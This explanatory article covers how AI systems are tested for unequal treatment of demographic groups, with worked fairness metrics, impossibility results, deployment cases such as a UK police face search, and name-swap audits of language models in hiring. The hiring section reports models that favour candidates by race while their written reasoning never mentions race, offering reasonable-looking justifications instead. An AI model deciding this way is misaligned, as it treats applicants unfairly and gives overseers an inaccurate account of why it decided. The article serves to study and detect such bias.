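# Testing AI systems in simulated and real-world settings for unequal treatment of demographic groups

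## What unequal treatment means and how a test measures it

AI systems now help decide which job applicants get an interview, which benefit claims officials investigate and whom the police stop after a camera raises an alert. To test such a system for unequal treatment, testers run it on people, or on stand-ins for people, and compare the results for different demographic groups, which are groups of people who share a characteristic such as sex, ethnicity, age or nationality. A disparity is a measured difference between groups in the system's decisions or errors, whatever its cause and whether or not it breaks a law. Its size depends on both the system and the test setting, which is everything around the system during the test, including its inputs and instructions, the cameras, the participants and the staff who act on its output.

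### Different treatment and different effects

Discrimination law commonly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under section 13 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably "because of" a protected characteristic, as when a recruiter discards an application on seeing a woman's name. Under section 19, indirect discrimination occurs when an employer or official applies one rule to everybody, the rule puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and whoever applies it cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A requirement of five unbroken years of work applies to all applicants but excludes more women than men wherever more women have taken time off to raise children.

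Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data does not reliably prevent either kind. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning, that many ordinary details correlate slightly with group membership, and that a model can combine enough of them to infer the group with high accuracy.

Suppose a screening tool rejects 60% of women and 40% of men. The tool may be responding to signs of sex, or applying a neutral-looking criterion that fewer women meet. The women who applied may also have had different qualifications, or the gap may be due to chance in a small sample. Direct discrimination is a claim about cause, and comparing rejection rates does not show what caused the gap. A matched-pair test gives better evidence of the cause because it submits two cases that are identical except for a sign of group membership, such as a name.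 Indirect discrimination also depends on whether the criterion is sufficiently justified, which cannot be determined statistically.

*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) points out that gaps can arise even when a score equals each person's true probability. Suppose an office flags everyone with a score above 50%. If the flagged people in one group mostly have a probability of 90%, and those in another group mostly have 60%, about 10% of the flags in the first group and 40% in the second will be mistaken.

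Unequal treatment can also occur without a gap in acceptance rates. In *How a socio-technical approach to AI auditing can change how we understand*, Galdon Clavell, Aumaitre and Calders describe a hypothetical company with such a poor reputation among women that only very strong female candidates apply. The company deliberately accepts men and women at equal rates, so its acceptance rates show no gap, but a model trained on its records learns to require stronger qualifications from women than from men.

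Philosophers disagree about how much a fairness measure can show. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman contrasts Brian Hedden's view, that one particular measure is a necessary condition of fairness, with her own, that an imbalance between kinds of error only suggests unfairness. For someone running a test, it is safer to follow Hellman and treat a disparity as a reason to look for its cause.

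### Four measures on one table

Suppose a benefits office uses software that scores every claim and flags those above a threshold for investigation. The office checks 100 claims from each of two groups. Of these, 50 in group A and 20 in group B actually need investigating.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged (true positives, TP) | 40 | 12 |
| Wrongly flagged (false positives, FP) | 10 | 12 |
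| Wrongly passed over (false negatives, FN) | 10 | 8 |
| Rightly passed over (true negatives, TN) | 40 | 68 |
| Everyone (N) | 100 | 100 |

Four measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / N | 50% | 24% | A |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 15% | A |
| False discovery rate | FP / (TP + FP) | 20% | 50% | B |
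| False positive share | FP / N | 10% | 12% | B |

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system selects, whether selection helps or harms them. The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged but are. It is higher in group A, so a blameless claimant there is more likely to be flagged. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who should not have been flagged, which is half in group B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry confuses the last two rates, defining the false positive rate as a share of the people predicted to have the trait.

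The false positive share is the number of wrongly flagged people divided by the total number of people in the group. Group B has a lower false positive rate but a higher false positive share, because it has more blameless members who can be wrongly flagged. The system flags 15% of Group B's 80 blameless members, which is 12 people, and 20% of the other group's 50, which is 10.

The right measure depends on what happens to people who are flagged. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose the false positive share for a welfare model because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. If a flag brought extra help instead, the more harmful mistake would be missing someone who needs it. The right measure would then be the false negative rate, FN / (FN + TP), which is 20% in group A and 40%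 in group B.

Selection rates are practical because testers can compare them without knowing who should have been flagged. Employment testers in the United States often apply a four-fifths rule. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this rule as counting a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. The rule concerns selection for something good, so in the invented office the relevant outcome is not being flagged. This happens to 50% of group A and 76% of group B, a ratio of 66%, which is well below the threshold. But equal selection rates can hide large differences in numbers. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that an employer who hires 50 of 100 male candidates and one of two female candidates passes the test.

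The other three measures need a correct answer for each case, which the records may not contain. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) raises this problem for criminal justice data, where researchers can observe only recorded reoffending. In the figures it cites, US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If police catch offenders from some groups more often than from others, error rates computed from those records will be misleading.

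### The impossibility result

In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, a US news organisation, examined COMPAS, a score that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were correct. Chouldechova showed that the two measures had to conflict mathematically because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. In the records she used, which covered 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, the rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

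Write p for the true rate in a group, the share of its members who should be flagged. Chouldechova's equation, put in terms of the false discovery rate (FDR), links it to the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR):

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [FDR / (1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have different true rates (p) but the same FDR and the same FNR, their FPRs must differ, provided the system makes some correct and some mistaken flags in each group. The condition is needed because a system that never flags anyone wrongly can have equal values on all three measures, even if it misses people.

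Suppose engineers improve the software's results for group B in the invented office until its FDR and FNR are both 20%, the same as group A's. The software then flags 16 of group B's claims correctly and 4 wrongly. The FPR for group B is 4 out of 80, or 5%, compared with 20% for group A. At least in principle, any two of the three measures can be equal across the groups, but the third will then differ.

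Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that are probabilities. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.3, 30% should in fact be flagged, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who should not be flagged have the same average score in both groups.
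- Balance for the positive class: people who should be flagged have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the true rates are equal or prediction is perfect. To prove this, let x be the average score, in both groups, of people who should not be flagged, and y the average score of those who should. Calibration requires the scores in a group to add up to the number of members who should be flagged. For group A that gives 50x + 50y = 50, and for group B it gives 80x + 20y = 20. The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the true rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and have many solutions. The proof doesn't depend on a computer producing the scores, so it applies equally to human judges.

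*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that no two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration can hold together when true rates differ between groups, except in degenerate cases.

Narrowing one gap does not always widen another. Suppose better data lets the office flag 40 claims correctly and 5 wrongly in group A, and 14 correctly and 6 wrongly in group B. Every gap then shrinks, though none disappears. The gap in selection rates falls from 26 percentage points to 25, in false positive rates from 5 to 2.5, in false discovery rates from 30 to about 19, and in false positive share from 2 to 1.

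Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, give the general rule behind this. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they take a weighted sum of the differences between groups in calibration and in average score. For yes-or-no outcomes, this total equals the score's mean squared error (the average squared distance between score and outcome) multiplied by a term for how unevenly the groups divide between the two outcomes. Greater accuracy therefore shrinks the total, by about a quarter in the example just given. A repair that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another. In their tests on the COMPAS data, standard repair methods tended to reduce one gap, enlarge another and increase the total. Gaps in opposite directions cancel in the total, however, so a more accurate system can still have a larger gap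 on one measure.

Exact equality is also stricter than what most testers require. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed small differences between groups and looked for models that kept the differences in false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of a flag all within that margin. They found many such models, even where true rates differed moderately between groups, and confirmed the result on five real datasets. This is consistent with an earlier proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that as the permitted margin approaches zero, either true rates must approach equality or prediction must approach perfection. The remaining question is how large a margin people should accept, which depends on what happens to someone the system flags by mistake.

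The theorems also assume that the true rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that equal error rates and equally reliable flags can hold at the same time once people change their behaviour in response to the rule.

### Chance, and the size of a test

Another 200 claims would have given the office somewhat different numbers. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that 95% of such ranges would contain the true value if testers repeated the exercise many times. The 5-point gap in false positive rates is based on 10 people out of 50 and 12 out of 80, and its interval runs from about −9 to +19 points. Because the interval includes zero, the gap is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, meaning that gaps this large would often appear by chance between groups with equal rates. The 30-point gap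 in false discovery rates has an interval from about 7 to 53 points and is significant. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size if it exists. With these numbers, the power to detect a true difference between 20% and 15% is a little over 10%. Raising it to 80% would require roughly 900 people in each group who should not be flagged, and repeated measurements on the same people do not count as new people. A result of "no significant difference" from a small test is therefore weak evidence of equal treatment. Making many comparisons creates the opposite problem, because twenty comparisons at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average even where no disparity exists.

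### From stored data to randomised trials

Researchers test a drug in the laboratory and then in phased trials on people, and Galdon Clavell and colleagues recommend the same caution for AI. The available tests range from highly artificial to fully real, and testers mostly give up control as the tests become more realistic.

Testers can run the system on stored data from old cases whose outcomes they know. They can repeat the run exactly, compare rival systems on identical inputs and use very large samples. But the data covers only people the old process recorded, and the test involves no live cameras, applicants or caseworkers. These limits can be serious. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Sariola and colleagues (2026) on hiring data that researchers had resampled to equalise the groups' base rates. The usual measures showed parity, but data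 from an audit study still revealed a disparity of about 10%.

A simulation replaces past cases with constructed ones, such as invented CVs, computer-generated faces or a language model playing a customer. It can cover situations missing from past records, including dangerous ones, and lets the system act over several steps. Testers still choose everything that goes into the test, but the test is less repeatable when a conversation can go differently each time, and the invented people may not resemble real ones.

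A live test with volunteers uses real people, lighting and equipment. The organisers know who each volunteer is, so they can check the system's answers. But they cannot hold the weather or the crowd constant, they rarely recruit thousands of people, and volunteers who know about the test may not behave like passers-by.

In a shadow run, the system processes live cases, but its output affects nobody. This tests the system on the real mix of people as they turn up. The organisers no longer choose who appears, and somebody has to work out the right answers afterwards. A shadow run also cannot show how staff would respond to the output.

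A pilot can show how people respond to an AI system, because the system's output affects people for a limited time. Staff may trust the system too much or overrule it more often for some groups than for others, and applicants may change their behavior. But mistakes in a pilot harm people, and if the system has entirely replaced the old procedure, there is nothing to compare it with.

Randomised trials restore that comparison. The organisers randomly choose which cases or staff members get the AI, so any difference in outcomes between the two arms comes from either the AI or chance. They control only this assignment, and everything else varies as it does in ordinary work. A trial can use real or hypothetical decisions, though hypothetical ones are less realistic. It also needs many participants because it tests whether the AI changes the gap between demographic groups, and a change in the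 gap is harder to detect than the gap itself.

The ISO/IEC 19795 series of international standards gives formal names to part of this range for biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by face, fingerprint or similar traits. ISO/IEC (2007) distinguishes technology evaluation, which uses previously collected samples, from scenario evaluation, in which test subjects give samples in real time. ISO/IEC (2012) covers operational evaluation, which tests systems already in the field, including pilots.

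## Disparities found after deployment, and the case for testing first

Tests on stored data can be cheap, yet organisations have put systems into use without making the comparison between demographic groups that would have revealed unequal treatment. A US health-risk score, Twitter's photo cropping and the face search on Britain's Police National Database all treated groups unequally for years before the public learned of it.

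### A health score that predicted cost

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large teaching hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, 26% more than the white patients' average of 3.8, so they had to be sicker to get the same help. If the hospital had selected equally sick patients regardless of race, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

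The software predicted each patient's costs for the following year, as a stand-in for how ill the patient would be, and did not use race. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The score was about equally reliable as a forecast of cost for both groups and would have passed a calibration check. Industry evaluations of such products also judged them by how well they predicted cost.

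Comparing the score with illness in stored data would have caught the problem, and the hospital already held the diagnoses and laboratory results. Obermeyer and colleagues later worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost. With that version, the excess illness among Black patients at a given score was 84% lower.

### Twitter's photo previews

Starting in 2018, Twitter automatically cropped large photos to fit its previews. A model trained on records of where people look first scored every point in a picture, and the software cropped around the highest-scoring point. In September 2020, users posted long images with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and complained that the preview kept showing the white face.

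Twitter had tested its image-cropping algorithm for bias before launch. Its staff combined two faces from different groups in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the point the algorithm scored highest. They repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups and found no bias. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), three of the company's researchers, ran a much larger version of the test on photographs of celebrities for *Image Cropping on Twitter*. The crop departed from an even split by 8 percentage points in favour of women over men, 4 in favour of white over Black people, and 7 in favour of white women over Black women.

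The first test may have missed this disparity because it used too few pairs. If a 4-point departure means that the white face won 54 times in 100, a test with 200 pairs had only about a 20% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance would have required roughly 1,200 pairs. The same design with more pairs and more varied photographs would probably have caught the disparity.

Yee and colleagues also criticised cropping around a single point, which can show one face and cut out another that scored almost the same. They doubted that equal rates across groups would be enough, since users would still have no say in whom the preview showed. In 2021 Twitter began showing whole pictures instead of crops.

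### The face search on the Police National Database

British police can submit a still from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera to the Police National Database. Software compares the face with about 19 million custody photographs and returns a list of candidates. Police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. A trained operator looks through the candidates, and an investigating officer reviews any match. A false match mainly endangers people in the database, who may become suspects in a crime they had nothing to do with.

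The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, introduced the current algorithm, made by the German company Cognitec, in 2021. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the ministry's tests the following year showed seven times as many correct matches as before, but also more false positives for women than for men and uneven performance across ethnic groups. The Home Office agreed the contracts for the independent test only in March 2024, according to *Biometrics*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Lord Hanson (2025).

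The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results. The laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 people recruited from film extras agencies and the police cadets to search about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men. In 3,914 searches the database held no picture of the person, so any candidate returned was wrong. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is here the share of those searches that returned a candidate above the threshold.

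| FPIR at threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. It was 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men. All of these differences are statistically significant except the one between Asian and Black people. The ratios are less reliable. Black women's rate was almost 100 times white women's, but white women's rate is so low that it probably comes from a single volunteer. At a threshold of 0.70, the ratio falls to about five, while the gap grows from 10 to 57 percentage points.

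At a threshold of 0.90 there were no false positives, but the true positive identification rate (TPIR), the share of searches for people in the database that find them, differed between groups. It was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

The results also depend on whom the police search for. When the laboratory reweighted its searches to match arrest numbers and used a threshold of 0.70, Black women made up 9% of the wrong top candidates but 1% of the arrests, while white men made up 29% of the wrong top candidates and 69% of the arrests. The real gap may be smaller, because the test database held equal numbers from each group, and a database with a larger share of white faces would contain more potential wrong matches for white suspects.

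Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. According to documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained, the share of searches producing a potential match then fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. The chiefs' lead for the database told DESIblitz that they reversed it to "best protect the public" and had reissued training and guidance.

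Nobody outside the police can judge that trade-off from the published figures. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of the correct matches on the volunteers' photographs, but in real use it removed three-quarters of the potential matches. Perhaps most of the removed candidates were the wrong people, or perhaps blurred CCTV stills score so low that a high threshold also excludes the right ones. Checking a sample of the removed candidates against closed cases would help show how many were correct matches.

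The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to disclose the current threshold. But the Home Office says that, at the setting police use, the software finds the person in over 99% of searches for someone who is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the algorithm reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large.

The minister Sarah Jones told Parliament in *Police* (2026) that the Home Office received draft findings in March 2024. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, learned of the bias about 20 months later, a week before it responded publicly. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite regular contact, and asked the Home Office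 for "urgent clarity".

The elected commissioners who oversee police forces were harsher. In *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*, Preston, Lowe and colleagues (2025) concluded that police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards. They wrote that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but "that is more by luck than design", and called for independent assessment before deployment. A similar test to the laboratory's would have caught this disparity before the 2021 upgrade, since the laboratory's test needed only volunteers' photographs, custody images and a copy of the software.

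The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same volunteers' photographs. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a wrong match was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group. Gaps between groups appeared outside that range. At a threshold of 7,727, for example, the software found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women.

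In March 2026, Jones gave no date when asked about forces receiving the new algorithm, but promised operational tests "in the coming months", followed by decisions about the rollout. In November 2026, the police inspectorate found that the algorithm in use was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage.

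### Why test before deployment

None of these disparities came from the software's accuracy alone. The health score forecast cost well, but using cost to allocate care caused harm. Twitter cropped pictures around a single point, so small differences in score cut people out. With the police database, the size of the gap depends on the threshold a chief constable sets and on whose photographs officers submit. A developer who tests a component cannot know all this, so the organisation that will use the system has to test it as configured, and some buyers are poorly prepared to do so. Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026) reports a warning from the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, William Webster, that police forces acquire such tools without fully understanding them.

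Another reason to test before deployment is that the harm is hard to undo. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away after a database search matched him with the suspect. They held him for almost ten hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the database held his photograph only because of an earlier wrongful arrest. It now holds a second photograph of him. An apology does not remove the arrest from his history, and he sometimes needs security clearance for his work. Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful and said that it rested on officers' own visual assessment after the match. The force had also told Choudhury that bias in the technology may have played a part, though one case cannot establish that it did.

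Organisations also come to depend on a system once they use it. The higher threshold lasted only about a month because investigators had grown used to a certain number of leads. Setting it before deployment would have taken no leads away from them. Organisations can still pause a system, but this protects people only from that point on. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that Essex Police paused its live face recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias problems.

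Waiting for evidence from use also works only if somebody collects it. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the database, according to the documents Wilding and Boffey saw, but nobody knew how many people officers had questioned after a false match. The Metropolitan Police published no demographic data on the arrests from its early trials of live cameras, as the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) found. People who lose out may not be able to complain. A patient passed over because of a risk score is unlikely to know that the score exists. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the disparity only because one hospital's records combined race, scores and illness. In a planned test, the organisers can record each participant's group from the start.

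### Objections and replies

Testing takes time, and people go without a system's benefits in the meantime. Gikay (2026), responding to a government consultation, argues that face recognition has proved effective in catching suspects and people wanted by the courts. A long delay to the 2021 upgrade would also have kept older software in use that was less accurate and had similar problems with bias.

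But these tests need not take long. Checking the health score required no new data. The National Physical Laboratory reused photographs collected in 2022 for a test of another algorithm, and delivered its initial findings within about seven months of the contracts. The Home Office had the final report for nearly eight months before publishing it. Where the existing system is known to be worse, a short test followed by a limited release is better than a long wait. This is a reason to move quickly with the operational tests of the Idemia algorithm, since forces are still using one with known disparities.

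A harder problem is that no test fully matches real use. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, and most showed the face from the front, but inspectors found that officers had submitted blurred images and images with several faces. Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate also found that a "sizeable portion" of the custody photographs collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The real database is about 100 times larger than the test database, so each search has many more chances of finding a lookalike.

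These differences cast much more doubt on a passed test than on a failed one. If software makes ten times as many mistakes for one group on clear photographs, the buyer has good reason to stop and investigate, even though the gap on blurred images may be larger or smaller. The buyer can also make the test more like actual use, for instance by adding CCTV stills from solved cases or by reweighting the searches as the laboratory did.

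Passing a test can therefore give false assurance, as it did for Twitter. The Idemia software made no errors at the recommended thresholds, but the same risk applies because the test included only 60 Black women. If 5% of Black women were prone to false matches at those settings, a random sample of 60 would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. The laboratory adds to the risk by defining a system as fair if its differences between groups are not statistically significant. At a threshold of 2,010, the Idemia software wrongly matched 9.1% of Black women and 3.2% of white women, and even that difference was not statistically significant.

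To guard against false assurance, a report that a system passed should state the threshold, the kind of images, the number of people in each group and the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected. Monitoring also has to continue after launch, as the Home Office promises for the new service in its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test. Skipping the test would not prevent false assurance, because people would still assume the system worked.

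Finally, the human process that a system replaces may be worse. Officers and doctors have biases too, and rejecting every system with a measurable disparity could preserve a larger one. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it depends on someone comparing the system with the human process. Sometimes the relevant alternative is a different design rather than human judgement. Twitter could show the whole picture, and the hospital could use a score that predicted health as well as cost.

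Officers still decide whether a candidate from the police database is the suspect. The Home Office relies on that check as a safeguard, but the laboratory did not test it, and inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries. To show that officers using the database are fairer than officers working alone, the police would have to test both on the same images and compare their errors by ethnicity and sex.

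## Swapping names on otherwise identical cases, and what realistic detail changes

Researchers found the gaps in the health score and the police database by comparing whole groups of people. A matched-pair test instead changes only a detail that signals a person's group, such as a name, and checks whether the decision changes. Economists developed the method to study human employers, and researchers now use it widely on language models. A model that treats names alike when given a minimal prompt may treat them differently when the prompt resembles a real recruiter's instructions.

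### The method, step by step

In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the experiment that made the method famous. They answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under names distinctive of either white or Black Americans. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) recounts that résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies and found a smaller gap of 1.6 points after allowing for employer and occupation.

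Gao and colleagues then put language models in the employer's place. Their study shows the usual steps:

1. Build the base case. They took 6,006 US job postings and invented four candidates for each, with an education, a work history, an age and a sex.
2. Add the group signal. Each candidate appeared twice, once under a distinctively white name and once under a distinctively Black one, which made 24,024 pairs.
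3. Put both versions to the model separately, with the same instruction. Here the model acted as a hiring manager and answered yes or no to a phone interview.
4. Compare the answers within each pair. Most pairs get the same answer twice, so the gap comes entirely from pairs in which only one version succeeds.

With GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, only the white name succeeded in 953 pairs and only the Black name in 443. The paired difference in acceptance is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues tested this difference against chance with McNemar's test, which subtracts one from the difference between the two counts, squares the result and divides it by the sum of the counts. The result is 509² / 1,396, or about 186, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Because the four pairs that share each posting are not fully independent, the researchers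 also resampled whole postings, which gave an interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same résumé can succeed on one run and fail on the next, and one changed decision is weak evidence that the name mattered. Testers can run each version several times and compare the averages, or turn down the "temperature", the setting that controls the randomness. Gao and colleagues set it to zero, though even that does not guarantee identical answers. Testers can also submit each résumé twice under the same name and count how many decisions change anyway.

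When a model compares two candidates, the tester also has to swap their order. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models pairs of résumés and found that most of them substantially favoured whichever came first.

### What a name can signal

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a name conveys education, income and citizenship as well as race and sex, and notes that "Mrs." reveals marital status. A model that gives lower scores to applicants with Black-sounding names may therefore be responding to race or to assumed class. The applicant loses out either way, but a fix aimed only at race could leave a class penalty in place.

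With only five names per group, an unusual result for one name can be mistaken for a group effect, so it helps to use many names. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names for each group. AI systems can also respond differently to common and rare names, so *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) controlled its 120 names for frequency.

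Profiles can also signal group membership too weakly. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind 504 complete profiles, which included names, club memberships and languages. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic profiles at least 98.5% of the time, but the Native American ones only 48% of the time and the white ones 8%, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. A test may therefore find no gap for Native American applicants because the model did not recognise them as Native American.

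Adding more cues makes a profile more recognisable but makes it harder to tell which cue had the effect. In the main experiment by Keita and colleagues, the women's résumés contained words such as "empathetic" and the men's words such as "decisive". To separate the cues, the researchers crossed names and wording on 300 résumés. The male-coded wording raised the model's salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and recruiter role, while a male name, title and pronoun raised it in only four.

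Removing names does not reliably hide a person's demographic group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of nine models in which the wording of résumés without names still revealed demographic identity.

### Adding a real company to the prompt

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked whether a model that passes a test with a bare prompt still passes when the prompt looks more like real work. They used 111 real résumés from people in information technology, after dropping nine very long ones. Names and pronouns marked each candidate as Black or white and as a man or a woman. They tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four that anyone can download (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3).

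Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias:

- a short reminder that discrimination by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal;
- a forceful warning, from earlier work by Tamkin and colleagues, against discriminating either against disadvantaged groups or in their favour;
- advice to look for hidden assumptions, and to check that any requirement a candidate lacks is truly necessary;
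- a long statement of principles, which warned that favouring candidates by race in either direction replaces one bias with another.

The simple setting added little else. The realistic setting added a company's name, usually the job's location, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Karvonen and Marks used Meta, General Motors and Palantir. In some runs they also told the model that the job had drawn over 200 applications for 10 interviews, and instructed it to accept only people in roughly the top 10%.

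The table gives the results with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model accepted more Black than white candidates.

| Model | Accepted, simple | Accepted, realistic | Gap, simple (points) | Gap, realistic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84% | 68% | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 1.1 | 6.6 |
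| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 |

The race gap was small for every model in the simple setting but reached almost 12 percentage points in the realistic one, even though two of the instructions warned against favouring disadvantaged groups. The gender gaps favoured women and were mostly smaller. GPT-4o already had a gender gap in the simple setting, where its acceptance rate was nearly 4 points higher for women than for men, and the gap was about 6 points in the realistic setting.

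Meta's description includes phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds, which might explain the direction of the gaps. When Karvonen and Marks deleted those phrases and retested the three commercial models, gaps of similar size remained.

Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer reduced the race gap in the commercial models to between 0 and 4 points. Adding the top-10% rule raised it back to between 5 and 8 points. In these runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected almost everyone under the rule.

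Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning. In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet reasoned at greater length and favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the name on 63 résumés, and its reasoning on those did not mention race or gender either. For example, it passed a military IT specialist named Tamika Williams on the grounds that the skills would transfer to a private company. It rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly because of the outdated format and the lack of experience at a modern technology company. A manager who read only one of these explanations would find it reasonable.

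The bias also appeared without names. Karvonen and Marks removed them and added a line saying the candidate belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). With Meta's details in the prompt, Mistral and the smaller Gemma-3 each accepted candidates from the Black colleges at a rate about 7.6 percentage points higher. A college can signal prestige as well as race, but a correction for race and gender, built from separate texts, removed most of this gap, which suggests that race played a large part.

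That correction changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent text as the model reads it. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and treated the difference between the averages as a direction that stands for race. They found a direction for gender in the same way. Then, while the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the groups along both directions. Average gaps fell below 2.5 points in every scenario and usually below 1. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The correction also changed some models' acceptance rates, from 53% to 67% for Gemma-3 12B with Meta's details, so an employer would have to reset the cut-off. It also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually lack.

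### How an easy test hides a gap

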